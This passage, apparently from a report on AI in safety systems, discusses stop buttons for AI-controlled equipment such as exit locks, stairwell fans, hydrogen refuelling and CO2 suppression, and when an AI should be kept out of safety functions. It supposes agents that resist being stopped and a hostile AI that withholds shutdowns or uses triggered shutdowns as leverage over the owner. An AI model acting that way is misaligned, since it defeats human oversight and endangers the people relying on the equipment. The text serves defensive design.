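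The AI Act also requires a high-risk system to have a stop button, so that the people assigned to oversee it can bring it to a halt in a safe state. Perez points out that no public authority may use this button, and that the Act doesn't settle questions such as what counts as a safe state or who is accountable if nobody acts in time. Of the 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI that he examined, only seven contain a binding requirement about stopping a system.

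He proposes more than a stop button, because an AI agent may run in several places at once and may resist attempts to stop it. He would require companies to keep the ability to stop an agent at each site where someone could halt it, and would give authorities emergency power to order the companies that run the underlying computing infrastructure to stop it. Because a stop can fail, he also wants fallbacks that work without AI.

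The escalator button still seems a good model for protective equipment, because the people in danger are often standing next to the machine. But the button has to do something different for each system, since stopping the fans that keep smoke out of a stairwell doesn't leave everyone safe the way stopping an escalator usually does. The table's entries are inferred from how the equipment works.

| Equipment under an AI's control | What the button should do | Cost if someone presses it without reason |
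|---|---|---|
| Magnetic lock on an exit | Cut the lock's power | The door is briefly insecure |
| Fans that keep smoke out of a stairwell | Disconnect the AI and let a conventional controller run the fans | Little, if the conventional controller works |
| Hydrogen refuelling | Close the valves and stop the pumps | An expensive interruption |
| Carbon dioxide fire suppression | Block the release while someone holds the button down | A real fire burns longer |

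For the fans, the button removes the AI but keeps the protection running, so people no longer depend on the AI staying in charge. The security agencies' advice on falling back to conventional operation allows for such a button, but the agencies leave the decision to the owner and operators. For carbon dioxide, a button that anyone may press is harder to justify, because a person who panics in a real fire could block the gas that would put it out. If the button works only while held down, the block at least ends when that person leaves.

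### Whether keeping AI out costs lives

A serious objection to this separation is that AI may detect danger before conventional equipment does. The hydrogen shutdown triggers only when the gas concentration at a sensor reaches 4 percent. An AI forecast could let people act while the concentration is still low, which might stop some accidents before the shutdown is needed.

Level D keeps much of this benefit because the AI can still warn people, but the response is slower because a person has to read the warning and decide what to do. That delay could matter a lot for hydrogen. Flehmig and colleagues describe forecasts of up to about 20 time steps. If each step matches the sensors' rate of about 1.6 readings a second, the forecast reaches only about 12 seconds ahead, which leaves very little time to study a map of the gas and turn on a fan.

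Designers could save that time by letting the AI start a shutdown but never block one. Suppose the conventional system fails in 0.07 percent of emergencies, like the voting system in the Triton section's example, and the AI independently catches 90 percent of the emergencies that system misses. Together they would fail in 0.007 percent. If the AI turned hostile and didn't start shutdowns, the failure rate would return to 0.07 percent, so people would be no worse off than without the AI. The real gain would be smaller, because both would rely on the same valves and perhaps the same sensors.

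This arrangement gives up level D, because the AI can trigger the safety function. A hostile AI could stop the refuelling at any time and use that as leverage over the owner. Where a shutdown costs only money, faster protection may justify that risk. The arrangement would be terrible for carbon dioxide, because the AI could kill people by starting the protective action.

False alarms also limit the benefit. Suppose one refuelling in 1,000 has a dangerous leak, and the AI detects 95 percent of leaks but also raises an alarm in 2 percent of safe refuellings. Only about one alarm in 22 would be real. An operator can compare each alarm with the sensors if the AI can only advise. But if the AI can start the shutdown itself, most of the shutdowns it causes will be needless, and staff will be tempted to disconnect it.

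The objection is strongest where no conventional system can do the job. Ståhl and Romani imagine a forklift whose AI watches for people and applies the emergency brake. One day it fails to recognise a colleague, and the driver stops the truck just in time. Simple sensors can't easily distinguish a person from a stack of boxes, so a rule against AI in safety functions would probably leave the forklift with no automatic braking for people. It makes more sense to allow the AI brake, test it thoroughly, record its failures, and connect the driver's pedal to the brakes in a way the AI can't interrupt.
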